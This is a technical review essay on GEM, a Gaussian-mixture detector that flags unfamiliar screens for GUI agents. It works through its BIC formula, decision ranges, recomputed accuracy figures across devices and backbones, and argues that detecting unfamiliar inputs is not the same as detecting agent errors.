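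Suppose a training set has only four distances: 9, 11, 17.5 and 18.5. The mixture starts with two components of equal weight, with means of 12 and 16 and standard deviations of 2. In the expectation step, the first component's shares of the four distances are 0.993, 0.953, 0.029 and 0.011. The maximisation step then moves the means to 10.14 and 17.81 and reduces the standard deviations to 1.48 and 1.28. The values barely change after the second round, when the first component has a mean of 10.00 and a standard deviation of 1.00, and the second has a mean of 18.00 and a standard deviation of 0.50.

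The process takes longer with thousands of overlapping distances, and it may converge on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. A common precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the best fit. Wu and colleagues report a fixed random seed but don't mention multiple starts.

### Choosing the number of components

Adding components never makes the best possible fit worse, so likelihood alone would always lead to the largest number allowed. GEM therefore uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for complexity. Wu and colleagues define it as

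$$\text{BIC}(m) = -2\log \mathcal{L}_m + m \log k$$

and choose the $m$ with the lowest value. They tried up to 15 components according to one part of the paper, and up to 10 according to another.

The penalty in this formula is lighter than the standard one, which charges $\log k$ for every free parameter. A one-dimensional mixture has $m$ means, $m$ variances and $m - 1$ free weights (the last weight follows from the others), which makes $3m - 1$. The standard criterion is therefore

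$$\text{BIC}(m) = -2\log \mathcal{L}_m + (3m - 1) \log k$$

The difference can change how many components GEM chooses. With 10,000 training pairs, $\log k$ is 9.2. Suppose a third component would raise the log-likelihood by 10, lowering the first term by 20. The paper's formula adds 9.2 for the extra component, so the total falls and GEM uses three components. The standard formula adds 27.6, so the total rises and GEM stays with two.

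Wu and colleagues may have used the standard version in their experiments anyway. The Python library scikit-learn has a built-in BIC function for Gaussian mixtures that counts all the free parameters. If they called that function, the formula in the paper is a slip that didn't affect their results. Their released code would show whether they did. Until someone checks it, a developer who implements GEM from the paper may end up with more components than the original had.

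Both versions probably allow too many components on this kind of data, because BIC assumes independent samples and many of the AITZ pairs are successive steps of one task, with the same instruction and similar screens. If every pair in the example were duplicated, the third component would raise the log-likelihood by 20 instead of 10, but $\log k$ would only rise from 9.2 to 9.9. The standard formula would then also select three components, although the duplicates contain no new information.

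### Which distances GEM accepts

For a new screenshot and instruction, GEM computes the embedding and its distance $d_t$ from the stored centroid. The decision is

$$f_{\text{OOD}}(s_t, x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lvert d_t - \mu_j \rvert \le n\sigma_j \text{ for some } j \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An output of 1 stops the agent. Wu and colleagues set $n = 3$ in their main experiments.

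With the components from the four-distance example, the accepted ranges are $10 \pm 3$ and $18 \pm 1.5$, or 7 to 13 and 16.5 to 19.5.

| Distance | Standard deviations from 10 | Standard deviations from 18 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 24.0 | Stop |
| 11 | 1.0 | 14.0 | Act |
| 14.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 | Stop |
| 18 | 8.0 | 0.0 | Act |
| 21 | 11.0 | 6.0 | Stop |

No single cut-off can reproduce these decisions, because the detector must accept distances of 11 and 18 but reject 14.8. Squaring the distances or taking their logarithms doesn't help, because their order stays the same. Setting both a minimum and a maximum doesn't help either, because any range that includes 11 and 18 also includes 14.8.

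Rejecting an input at distance 6 for being too close to the centroid can make sense, because the centroid is an average and there may be no training inputs near it. If the training embeddings lay on a circle, for example, the centroid would be the empty middle. In high dimensions, even a single round cloud normally has no points near its centre. With 1,000 independent dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, distances from the centre average about 31.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so an input at distance 20 would be unlike anything in the cloud.

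The number of standard deviations measures whether an input fits either component. The shares from the expectation step would be a poor basis for the decision because they must add up to 1 and so only compare the components with each other. If the two components have equal weight, for example, the first one's share of an input at 14.8 is more than 99.9%, even though the input fits neither.

If each component follows a bell curve, setting $n = 3$ accepts about 99.7% of familiar inputs, and setting $n = 2$ accepts about 95%. These rates apply to single screens, so false alarms still accumulate over a long task.

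### When the gaps close

GEM can reject distances between two groups only if their accepted ranges don't touch. For neighbouring components this requires

$$\mu_2 - \mu_1 > n(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)$$

In the example, the means are 8 apart and the ranges extend a combined 4.5 into the space between them, which leaves a gap of 3.5. If the groups were more spread out, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.2, the ranges would be 5.5 to 14.5 and 14.4 to 21.6. GEM would then accept everything from 5.5 to 21.6, including 14.8. The mixture would still have two components, but the detector would behave as if it had one wide range. Reducing $n$ to 2 would reopen the gap but cause more false alarms.

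A component with a small weight can do more damage than two moderately wide ones. Suppose 1% of the training inputs are widely scattered, and EM covers them with a third component that has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 5. Its accepted range runs from −1 to 29, which covers both of the other ranges and the gap between them. GEM would then accept every distance in the table. The third component's weight of only 0.01 doesn't prevent this, because GEM's decision rule ignores the weights.

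Using the density $p(d)$ would avoid this problem. If we include the scattered component and split the remaining weight equally between the other two, the density is about 0.0025 at distance 7 and 0.0008 at 14.8. A detector that warned whenever the density fell below 0.001 would accept the first and reject the second. The mixture detector in the OOD detection library pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*) uses this kind of density score, but on full embeddings instead of distances. It fits one bell curve to each class, so it needs class labels that a GUI agent doesn't have.

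Wu and colleagues assume that a limited number of bell curves can describe the training data. They warn in an appendix that this assumption may fail for highly anomalous GUI data with irregular or complex patterns.

For distances, the main danger is probably that GEM will miss unfamiliar inputs rather than raise false alarms. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least eight-ninths of any distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. Applied to the fitted components, this means that GEM with $n = 3$ must accept at least 89% of its own training inputs, however irregular they are. But the accepted ranges may extend well past the data. If a group's distances are spread evenly between 20 and 30, the best-fitting single bell curve has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 2.9. Its accepted range is roughly 16.3 to 33.7, which extends nearly four units beyond the training inputs on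 each side.

### What one distance leaves out

GEM reduces each embedding to its distance from the centroid, so it cannot distinguish points that lie at the same distance in different directions. This step comes before the stated limitation, which concerns the shape of the distribution, and it loses more information.

Suppose embeddings have just two coordinates. Two groups of training inputs lie around $(10, 0)$ and $(-10, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Two others lie around $(0, 18)$ and $(0, -18)$, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the groups in each pair are equally large, the centroid is $(0, 0)$, and the distances from it to the inputs form almost exactly the two components of the worked example.

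An unfamiliar input now arrives at $(6.6, 8.8)$. Its distance from the centroid is $\sqrt{6.6^2 + 8.8^2} = 11$, so GEM accepts it. But the input would look like an outlier on a plot, because the nearest group centre, $(10, 0)$, is 9.4 units away, more than nine of that group's standard deviations.

The example also has four groups but only two components, because opposite groups have the same distances. The number of components in GEM is therefore not a count of the apps or task types in the training data.

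The hardest apps for GEM to detect may be new ones that differ from the apps in AITZ about as much as those apps differ from one another. If the screens of the AITZ apps lie in various directions from the centroid, a new app's screens should lie in another direction at a similar distance, so GEM would let the agent go ahead. GEM should do better when the new inputs all differ from the training set in a shared way that changes their distance from the centroid, as desktop screens might for a phone agent.

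### Fitting the mixture to whole embeddings

The obvious way to keep direction is to fit the mixture to the embeddings themselves. A common score is then the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component:

$$S(e) = \min_j \sqrt{(e - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1} (e - \mu_j)}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is a vector and $\Sigma_j$ is the component's covariance matrix. GEM's rule is the one-dimensional case of this formula, with distances in place of embeddings. The score becomes $\min_j \lvert d - \mu_j \rvert / \sigma_j$, and GEM warns when the score exceeds $n$.

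Robotics researchers use the full version with models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots for shops, applies it to the internal representation from which the robot's model produces its actions. The paper uses a mixture because a robot can do the same task correctly in several ways, and a single bell curve would flag legitimate alternatives. The system also checks each joint separately, so an operator can see what made a state unusual. GEM uses a single distance, so its warning can't show whether the screen or the instruction was the problem.

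The full version is much harder to estimate. The table gives the amounts for three components, embeddings of 1,000 numbers and the 18,643 pairs in AITZ.

| Detector | What it compares a new input with | Numbers required |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | Typical distances from the centroid | 1,008 |
| One bell curve on embeddings | The centroid, allowing for direction | 501,500 |
| Three-component mixture on embeddings | The nearest of three centres, allowing for direction | 1,504,502 |
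| Nearest neighbour | Individual training inputs | 18.6 million, stored but not estimated |

Nearly all of GEM's parameters are coordinates of the centroid, and the mixture itself has only eight. In the full-space mixture, nearly all the parameters are entries in the covariance matrices. If a component accounts for 1,000 or fewer training pairs, its covariance matrix has no inverse, so the formula for $S(e)$ can't be evaluated.

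Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, dealt with this in two ways. They reduced each embedding to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training data varies most. At that size, a three-component mixture has 6,434 parameters. They also adjusted the covariance matrices so they could be inverted. They chose three components by testing on successful and failed robot runs, whereas GEM uses BIC. They ran EM from five random starts.

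Izzo and colleagues' system uses a small neural network to turn the mixture's score into a decision about whether a robot should act, reason first or abstain. They trained the network on labelled successes and failures, and blended the two to create the "reason first" examples. For the robot model SmolVLA, the best version combined image and instruction embeddings and had a macro F1 score (the average F1 over the three decisions) of 85.8%. It still reached 83% with 5% of the data, or about 3,200 samples, which is fewer than AITZ has. This is encouraging for a full-space mixture on a GUI agent, although these figures aren't comparable with GEM's.

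PCA discards directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. If an unfamiliar screen differs from those inputs only in the discarded directions, the detector can't detect the difference from the remaining 64 numbers.

Keeping every direction can also fail. In the earlier example of a round cloud with 1,000 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distances of familiar inputs average 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. An unfamiliar input that is ordinary in 999 dimensions but five standard deviations out in the last one scores about 1,024. That is well within the normal range, because ordinary variation in the other dimensions hides the unusual one. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the plain Mahalanobis distance does worse on unfamiliar inputs close to the training data. As a remedy, it proposes the relative distance, which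 Ren and colleagues later applied to text.

### Comparing with individual training inputs

Nearest-neighbour detectors don't fit any curves. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scored an image by its distance to the $k$-th closest training image, where $k$ is now a setting and not the size of the training set:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z = \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert_2}$$

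The detector warns when this distance exceeds a threshold, which is set using only familiar inputs, as in GEM. In the two-coordinate example, $(6.6, 8.8)$ has no training inputs near it, so a nearest-neighbour detector would flag it. It would also work for groups of any shape. This matters because Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their classifier's embeddings and found that those within each class did not follow a bell curve.

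On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the nearest-neighbour method had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. On a smaller classifier trained on ten kinds of object, it also did better on average (29.2% against 37.9%), but it did worse on photographs of house numbers (28.0% against 9.2%).

Searching a stored training set can be fast. With an efficient search library, processing an ImageNet photograph took 10.3 milliseconds, compared with 35.8 for the Mahalanobis method. Using a random 1% of the training images cut the time to 7.0 milliseconds with almost no change in FPR95. Any of these detectors would add little delay to the 0.77 seconds in Wu and colleagues' tests.

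Izzo and colleagues found the opposite ranking. With image embeddings alone, their mixture reached a macro F1 score of 84.3%, and their nearest-neighbour version reached 73.9%. That version used only the closest training input, so one odd example could affect its result more than in Sun and colleagues' method, which used the 50th closest for the smaller classifier and the 1,000th closest for ImageNet. Izzo and colleagues' nearest-neighbour version also deteriorated badly with only 64 samples. It is therefore unclear which method would work better on GUI inputs. Wu and colleagues included neither method in their baselines, so we can't tell from their experiments how much GEM loses by ignoring direction.

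Sun and colleagues divide each embedding by its length before comparing it with others, so that only its direction matters. This lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points in their ImageNet tests. Familiar images had longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so without this step, familiar images could be far apart just because their embeddings were long. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) notes that Mahalanobis distance also works better on embeddings rescaled this way.

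GEM's formulas contain no such rescaling, so an embedding's length affects its distance from the centroid. If screenshots behave like these photographs, and the training embeddings point in enough different directions for their centroid to lie near the origin, unfamiliar screens will tend to be closer to the centroid than familiar ones. A detector that warned only about large distances would then tend to flag familiar screens before unfamiliar ones. GEM could still catch the unfamiliar screens, because its accepted ranges have lower limits as well as upper ones.

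## How well does the mixture-model detector work across devices and backbones?

GEM labels 98.2% of inputs correctly on average across the eight datasets Wu and colleagues tested, but its performance varies widely between devices. It flags nearly every unfamiliar screen on phones and in browsers, but only about half of them on desktop computers. The backbone matters even more. With four of the nine models compared, GEM almost never flags an unfamiliar phone screen.

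### The test data

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on the training part of AITZ for seven epochs (passes through the data) and fitted GEM to the same inputs. The test part of AITZ supplied the familiar inputs. The unfamiliar ones came from five sources, two of which they split by device to make eight datasets:

- AndroidControl has 15,283 everyday tasks in 833 Android apps.
- OS-Kairos covers 12 Chinese and English phone apps. An automatic system collected the tasks and people then edited them.
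- Meta-GUI pairs dialogues with recordings of the actions taken in 11 phone apps.
- ScreenSpot has annotated screenshots from phones, computers and websites, and counts as three datasets.
- Omniact has about 9,800 pairs of screens and task descriptions, and counts as two datasets, one for desktop programs and one for websites.

They scored each dataset separately, mixing its inputs with the AITZ test set and asking each detector to tell the two apart.

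| Dataset | Best baseline | Its accuracy | GEM's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | Best-layer distance | 78.20 | 99.39 | +21.19 |
| OS-Kairos | TV score | 77.36 | 100.0 | +22.64 |
| Meta-GUI | Best-layer distance | 76.59 | 100.0 | +23.41 |
| ScreenSpot-Mobile | TV score | 65.54 | 100.0 | +34.46 |
| Omniact-Desktop | Best-layer distance | 91.15 | 89.53 | −1.62 |
| ScreenSpot-Desktop | Last-layer distance | 46.54 | 96.86 | +50.32 |
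| Omniact-Web | Best-layer distance | 86.03 | 100.0 | +13.97 |
| ScreenSpot-Web | Best-layer distance | 74.77 | 100.0 | +25.23 |

The differences average 23.70 percentage points, which is the "23.70%" improvement in the paper's abstract. Each difference compares GEM with the best of five baselines for that dataset. This is a demanding comparison, because no single baseline is the best on every dataset. Against best-layer distance alone, GEM's average gain is 24.8 points.

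### Finding the positive class

The paper also reports that GEM beats the baselines on precision, recall and F1 for all eight datasets. We need to know which class each row counts as positive before comparing these scores, because the matching AUROCs of top-k confidence and entropy in the pilot study suggest that the positive class differs between rows.

The published figures are enough to check. Let $q$ be the share of test inputs that belong to the positive class, $p$ the precision and $r$ the recall. The detector labels a share $rq$ of all inputs positive correctly and a share $rq(1/p - 1)$ positive wrongly. Its accuracy is therefore

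$$A = rq + (1 - q) - rq\left(\tfrac{1}{p} - 1\right) = 1 - q + rq\left(2 - \tfrac{1}{p}\right)$$

and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{1 - A}{1 - r(2 - 1/p)}$$

On AndroidControl, GEM's scores give $q = 0.36$ and best-layer distance's scores give $q = 0.64$. Both detectors were tested on the same mixture of inputs, so the positive class in one row must be the negative class in the other.

For GEM, familiar inputs are the positive class. Its scores on ScreenSpot-Desktop give $q = 0.93$. If that were the share of unfamiliar inputs, ScreenSpot-Desktop would have to be about 25 times as large as the AndroidControl sample. This is implausible because ScreenSpot-Desktop is only one part of a benchmark, while AndroidControl has 15,283 tasks. Among the baselines, the two distance detectors count unfamiliar inputs as positive throughout, while the TV score does so on computers and in browsers but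 counts familiar inputs as positive on phones.

Scoring both detectors with the same positive class changes one of the paper's conclusions. On Omniact-Desktop, Wu and colleagues concede that GEM is slightly less accurate than best-layer distance but point to large gains on the other measures, including an F1 of 93.55% against 80.94%. With a shared positive class, best-layer distance has the higher F1 whichever class is chosen. It scores 80.94% against about 72% for GEM if unfamiliar inputs are positive, and about 94.2% against 93.55% if familiar inputs are.

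### Warnings and false alarms

GEM's recall on familiar inputs is 100% on every dataset, so it gave no false alarms. Its only errors were unfamiliar inputs that it accepted.

| Dataset | Familiar share of test inputs | GEM: unfamiliar inputs flagged | Best-layer distance: unfamiliar inputs flagged | Best-layer distance: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | 36 | 99 | 94 | 50 |
| OS-Kairos | 85 | 100 | 67 | 24 |
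| Meta-GUI | 71 | 100 | 96 | 31 |
| ScreenSpot-Mobile | 90 | 100 | 93 | 40 |
| Omniact-Desktop | 76 | 56 | 78 | 5 |
| ScreenSpot-Desktop | 93 | 52 | 97 | 60 |
| Omniact-Web | 90 | 100 | 80 | 13 |
| ScreenSpot-Web | 92 | 100 | 97 | 27 |

(All values are percentages, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The false alarms are a share of familiar inputs.)

The first column is also the accuracy of a detector that never warns. It would average 79.1%, while the best baseline on each dataset averages 74.5%, and it would beat that baseline on five of the eight datasets. So accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors here.

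The baselines do badly partly because they set their cut-offs with the Youden index, which gives equal weight to the familiar and unfamiliar groups, whatever their sizes. On ScreenSpot-Desktop, best-layer distance flags 97% of the unfamiliar screens but also 60% of the familiar ones. Because 93% of the inputs are familiar, its accuracy is only 43.46%. With the cut-off moved to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the same distances would score at least 88.7%, even if they missed every unfamiliar screen. Much of the 50-point gap on that dataset therefore comes from the choice of cut-off rather than from how well the embeddings separate the groups.

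Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of familiar inputs accepted and the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged, is a fairer measure because the baselines were tuned with the Youden index, which maximises it. On this measure, GEM averages about 94.2% and best-layer distance about 78.2%, so GEM's lead falls from 24.8 points to 16. That is still a large lead, particularly because best-layer distance used unfamiliar examples to choose its layer and cut-off, while GEM needed none to set its boundaries.

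That lead comes entirely from phones and browsers. On the two desktop datasets, GEM averages 77.2% and best-layer distance averages 77.5%. GEM still has a practical advantage there because a user would never see a false alarm, but an agent trained on phones would go ahead on nearly half of the desktop screens it encountered.

### An odd pattern across devices

GEM flags 99% of AndroidControl but about half of each desktop dataset. One would expect the opposite, because a desktop screen looks much less like an Android app than another Android app does, and the older distance detectors did work better on computers than on phones.

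GEM reduces each embedding to one distance, which discards its direction. That may explain the desktop result, but it wouldn't explain why GEM flags every website in Omniact and only 56% of the desktop programs. Both desktop datasets contain screens from more than one operating system. A breakdown by system would help, because GEM may miss almost all the screens from one system and catch those from another.

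The phone result is harder to accept at face value. Wu and colleagues credit GEM with capturing "subtle high-dimensional differences" between the two groups. But GEM decides from a single distance, and this distance separates AITZ from three other phone datasets without one reported error. AndroidControl covers 833 apps and AITZ more than 70, both on Android, so the two very probably share some apps. A detector of unfamiliar apps should accept at least some screens from those shared apps, yet GEM flags 99% of AndroidControl.

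A likely explanation is that GEM partly detects which dataset an input came from. Datasets differ in ways that have little to do with the app on the screen, such as screenshot size, language and the style of the instructions. For example, OS-Kairos includes Chinese apps, and Meta-GUI takes its requests from dialogues. The AITZ test inputs share all these traits with the training inputs, which would explain why GEM accepts every test input.

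Two experiments would help settle this. The simpler one would give all the screenshots the same dimensions, rewrite the instructions in one style, and check whether the scores drop. The better one would use only AITZ, leaving ten of its apps out of training and using their screens as the unfamiliar inputs. The familiar and unfamiliar screens would then share recording conditions, and only the apps would be new. The published experiments include neither test, so GEM's scores on phones probably overstate how well it would recognise a newly installed app on the user's own phone.

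### Nine backbones

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with nine backbones to see whether GEM works with other models. These include general models from Alibaba's Qwen family, agents built for interfaces (UI-TARS and two versions of OS-Atlas), and two older image-and-text systems, LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP for images combined with BERT for text. Here they report only accuracy and F1, and combine the datasets for each kind of device.

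Those two numbers are enough to work out how often GEM warned. The F1 score is

$$F = \frac{2T}{2T + (1 - A)}$$

where $T$ is the share of all inputs that are familiar and correctly accepted, and $1 - A$ is the share of errors of either kind. Rearranging gives

$$T = \frac{F(1 - A)}{2(1 - F)}$$

With OS-Atlas on browser data, GEM's accuracy is 83.02% and its F1 is 90.72%, so $T$ is 0.83. All of the accuracy comes from accepting familiar inputs, and none from correct warnings. The two browser datasets add about 20 unfamiliar inputs for every 100 familiar ones, so a detector that never warned would also score 83.0% in accuracy and 90.7% in F1.

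| Backbone | Accuracy: phone | Accuracy: computer | Accuracy: browser | Flagged: phone | Flagged: computer | Flagged: browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.78 | 89.97 | 100.0 | >99 | 64 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.51 | 87.63 | 100.0 | 99 | 56 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 98.64 | 88.41 | 100.0 | 98 | 58 | 100 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 97.94 | 83.22 | 98.28 | 97 | 40 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.77 | 88.44 | 100.0 | 91 | 59 | 100 |
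| OS-Atlas-7B, Base and Pro | 33.08 | 74.29 | 83.02 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| BLIP with BERT | 30.04 | 77.81 | 88.38 | 2 | 20 | 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.83 | 72.44 | 83.11 | <1 | 1 | <1 |
| *No warnings at all* | *28.7* | *72.1* | *83.0* | *0* | *0* | *0* |

(All values are percentages. "Flagged" is the calculated share of unfamiliar inputs on which GEM warned.)

With five of the backbones, GEM works well on phones and in browsers but catches only 40% to 64% of desktop screens, so the weakness on desktops isn't peculiar to Qwen2-VL-7B. With OS-Atlas and LLaVA-1.5, GEM accepts nearly everything on every device. BLIP with BERT is a little better but still accepts two-thirds of the browser screens and almost all of the phone screens.

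Even the worst backbone reaches 83% accuracy on browser inputs, but the browser accuracies are misleading on their own. Accuracy is far lower on phones only because most of the phone inputs are unfamiliar.

The two versions of OS-Atlas have identical scores, to two decimal places, on all three devices. The most likely reason is that they have the same encoder, the part of the model that turns the input into embeddings before the language model processes it. GEM uses only the encoder. If so, the comparison covers eight encoders, not nine, and GEM would give the same warnings for two agents that were trained differently, as long as the training left the encoder unchanged.

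### Why some backbones fail

Wu and colleagues say OS-Atlas got this result because its developers had already trained it on most of the phone datasets in the test. In one version of the paper, they add that this training also changed the vision encoder, but the final version leaves this out.

If OS-Atlas was trained on these screens, they aren't unfamiliar to it, and a detector that accepts them isn't necessarily wrong. But that exposure wouldn't directly explain why GEM accepts them, because GEM measures only distance from the AITZ inputs, which don't include AndroidControl screens. Exposure could matter indirectly, if broad training on interfaces taught the encoder to represent them all in much the same way. Exposure to phone screens also leaves the browser results unexplained, where GEM gives no useful warnings with OS-Atlas either. And GEM works well on phones with UI-TARS, which Wu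 and colleagues also describe as having abundant and diverse training data. A breakdown by dataset would help, because if exposure is the cause, GEM should fail on the datasets in OS-Atlas's training and succeed on the rest.

The proposed explanation for GEM's failure on LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP is that their encoders capture too little image detail. This is plausible because small text and icons carry much of the information on a screen. Someone could test it by blurring or shrinking the screenshots given to a Qwen model and checking whether GEM fails in the same way.

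A smaller gap appears on phones, where GEM does worse with Qwen2.5-VL-3B than with the smaller and older Qwen2-VL-2B. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's encoder, which divides an image into windows of 112 by 112 pixels, processes them separately and combines them late. The older encoder relates all parts of the image from the start. The paper's results count against this explanation, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the same windowed design and the highest phone score of all, and the 3B model is level with the 2B one on computers.

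None of these explanations comes from an experiment that changed one factor and kept the others fixed. The paper also leaves open whether the problem lies in GEM's encoder or its decision rule. GEM may fail because the encoder produces overlapping distances, or because one mixture component is so wide that its accepted range covers everything. In the second case, a different decision rule might work. AUROC would help distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the ranking of the distances, not on the accepted ranges, but the paper reports it only for the baselines.

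### The encoder or the intervals?

GEM differs from best-layer distance in two main ways. It takes its embeddings from the encoder rather than from one of the language model's 28 layers, and it accepts several ranges of distance instead of using a single cut-off. Wu and colleagues emphasise the ranges, but the experiments change both at once, so they don't separate the effects of the two changes.

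Separating the effect of the mixture model from that of the encoder would require testing two more detectors. One would apply a single cut-off to the encoder's distances, and if it did nearly as well as GEM, the mixture model would be mostly unnecessary. The other would apply GEM's ranges to distances from the best language-model layer. The choice of encoder would matter little if this detector came close to GEM's performance.

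The backbone comparison gives some indirect evidence that the ranges achieve very little without a suitable encoder. With the same decision rule, the share of phone screens flagged varies from under 1% to over 99% across backbones. It is less clear how much the ranges add to a suitable encoder.

The layer analysis doesn't settle this, because it uses only single-layer distances from the language model. Wu and colleagues suggest that AUROC rises again in the last two layers because the agent has formed a kind of confidence estimate by then. That explanation fits poorly with the pilot study, where the agent's output probabilities were among the weaker signals. The evidence for the ninth layer also comes from one backbone, and another layer did better on half of the datasets.

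An ablation, an experiment that varies one part of a method, comes closer. Wu and colleagues raised the maximum number of components from 1 to 15. With a maximum of one, the detector fits a single bell curve and accepts one range around it, so this setting measures what the encoder achieves without a mixture. At the high end, further increases made almost no difference, and they infer that the search probably included the true number of clusters. But the results would level off anyway, because once the limit exceeds the number of components with the best BIC score, raising it further doesn't change the chosen mixture. That number may not correspond to real groups in the data.

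### The width of the ranges

A second ablation varied the width of the accepted ranges from one to five standard deviations. Accuracy was highest at two standard deviations on all three device types. Several other measures fell sharply with wider ranges because GEM accepted more unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that three, which they used in their main experiments, is a reasonable choice.

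The evidence favours a width of two standard deviations. There is a reasonable case for keeping three, since it is a common convention and choosing the width by test score means using unfamiliar examples. With three, the main results may slightly understate what GEM can do.

The ablation also implies that the accepted ranges extend well beyond the distances of familiar inputs, at least at three standard deviations. If the distances followed the fitted bell curves and the ranges didn't overlap, narrowing the ranges to two standard deviations would cause false alarms on about 5% of familiar inputs. In browsers, where 83% of the inputs are familiar, accuracy would fall by about four points. But GEM already scores 100% there at three standard deviations, and a setting that does at least as well can cause almost no false alarms. Some of the desktop screens that GEM misses may lie in the extra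 space, so narrowing the ranges could perhaps catch more of them without causing more false alarms.

### Running cost

GEM adds 4.9% to training time and 6.5% to testing time, or about one extra second over a 20-step task. The delay should be even less noticeable with agents that write out their reasoning before each action, since this makes each step longer without adding to GEM's time.

The training time GEM adds, as a percentage, depends on how many epochs the developer trains for. GEM needs one extra pass through the training data, without updating the model. Training on an example usually takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so one extra pass after seven epochs should add roughly 1/21, or 4.8%, close to what Wu and colleagues measured. For an agent trained for a single epoch, the same calculation gives about a third. That is still manageable, but no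 longer negligible for a company with millions of recorded steps. The company could fit GEM to a random sample of those steps, since a few thousand distances are enough to estimate a handful of bell curves.

### Evidence from other teams

No other team appears to have published a replication of GEM, although the code is public. All the results above come from one research group and one training dataset, and the main comparison uses one fine-tuned agent with a single random seed.

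The closest independent evidence is the benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, which covers related methods but scores them on predicting wrong clicks. It bears on whether embeddings can work across backbones because it includes a family of density estimators and small classifiers, nearly all of which use a model's internal states. Between two general Qwen models and two models specialised for interfaces, this family's AUROC rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, while methods that ask the model for its confidence lost 3.7. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult version of ScreenSpot with professional software, changing the size or type of model shifted the family's AUROC by at most 1.8 points. Methods that compare several sampled answers lost 27.7 points when the Qwen model grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

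So not all detectors that use embeddings are sensitive to the backbone. The comparison somewhat favors the methods Kumar and colleagues tested, because they refitted each one for every model and dataset, using a held-out fifth of the data, and didn't test OS-Atlas or the older image-and-text systems with which GEM fails. GEM also refits its mixture for each backbone, but with AITZ as its only reference and without any examples of the agent's mistakes.

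## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs reveal what the agent cannot do?

Wu and colleagues describe GEM's distances as reflecting the agent's "capability boundary". Their experiments, however, measure how well those distances separate AITZ from other datasets. To treat a GEM warning as a sign that the agent is about to fail, and the absence of one as a sign that it will succeed, we need three assumptions:

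- An input whose distance from the centroid falls outside the accepted ranges is unlike the training data.
- The agent acts wrongly on inputs unlike the training data.
- The agent acts correctly on inputs like the training data.

Each of these assumptions sometimes fails, so it matters how often. The evidence is strongest against the assumption about familiar inputs.

### Scoring a detector on errors

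In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that OOD detection is only a stand-in for what developers want, which is to catch a model's mistakes. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for the input $x$. A perfect out-of-model-scope detector flags exactly the inputs outside $\mathcal{D}_f$. For a GUI agent, $x$ is a screenshot with an instruction, and $\Omega(x)$ would have to be a set of acceptable actions, since more than one tap can move a task forward.

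A model's scope, the set of inputs it handles correctly, changes whenever developers retrain it, but the training distribution doesn't depend on the model. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would therefore give the same warnings for a good agent and a bad one trained on the same recordings. It would stop the agent on unfamiliar inputs that the agent would have handled correctly, and it would miss every mistake the agent makes on familiar ones.

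A model's scope, meaning the inputs it handles correctly, is also easier to define than the limits of its training distribution. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The data don't determine at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can check which ones the classifier gets wrong. Similarly, when an app changes a little with every update, there is no clear point at which it becomes out-of-distribution.

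To measure the two gaps, they built 27 OOD datasets by pairing each of three standard image collections with nine sources of unfamiliar images: three collections with different classes, three distortions such as blur, and three adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause an error. Using two network architectures with each dataset gave 54 scenarios.

They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the dataset labels to identify the unfamiliar images. When those images showed new classes, even this detector missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors. With distortions and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

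The ranking of real detectors also depended on whether they were judged on catching errors or unfamiliar inputs. The researchers compared six, including Mahalanobis distance and the maximum class probability. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead at catching unfamiliar inputs. A developer who chose a detector by how well it catches unfamiliar inputs could therefore choose one that misses more errors.

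### Errors on familiar screens

The 7% figure depends on the mixture of inputs. Let $u$ be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, $e_u$ the model's error rate on them, and $e_f$ its error rate on familiar inputs. If we score a perfect OOD detector on errors, we get

$$\text{recall} = \frac{u\,e_u}{u\,e_u + (1-u)\,e_f}, \qquad \text{precision} = e_u$$

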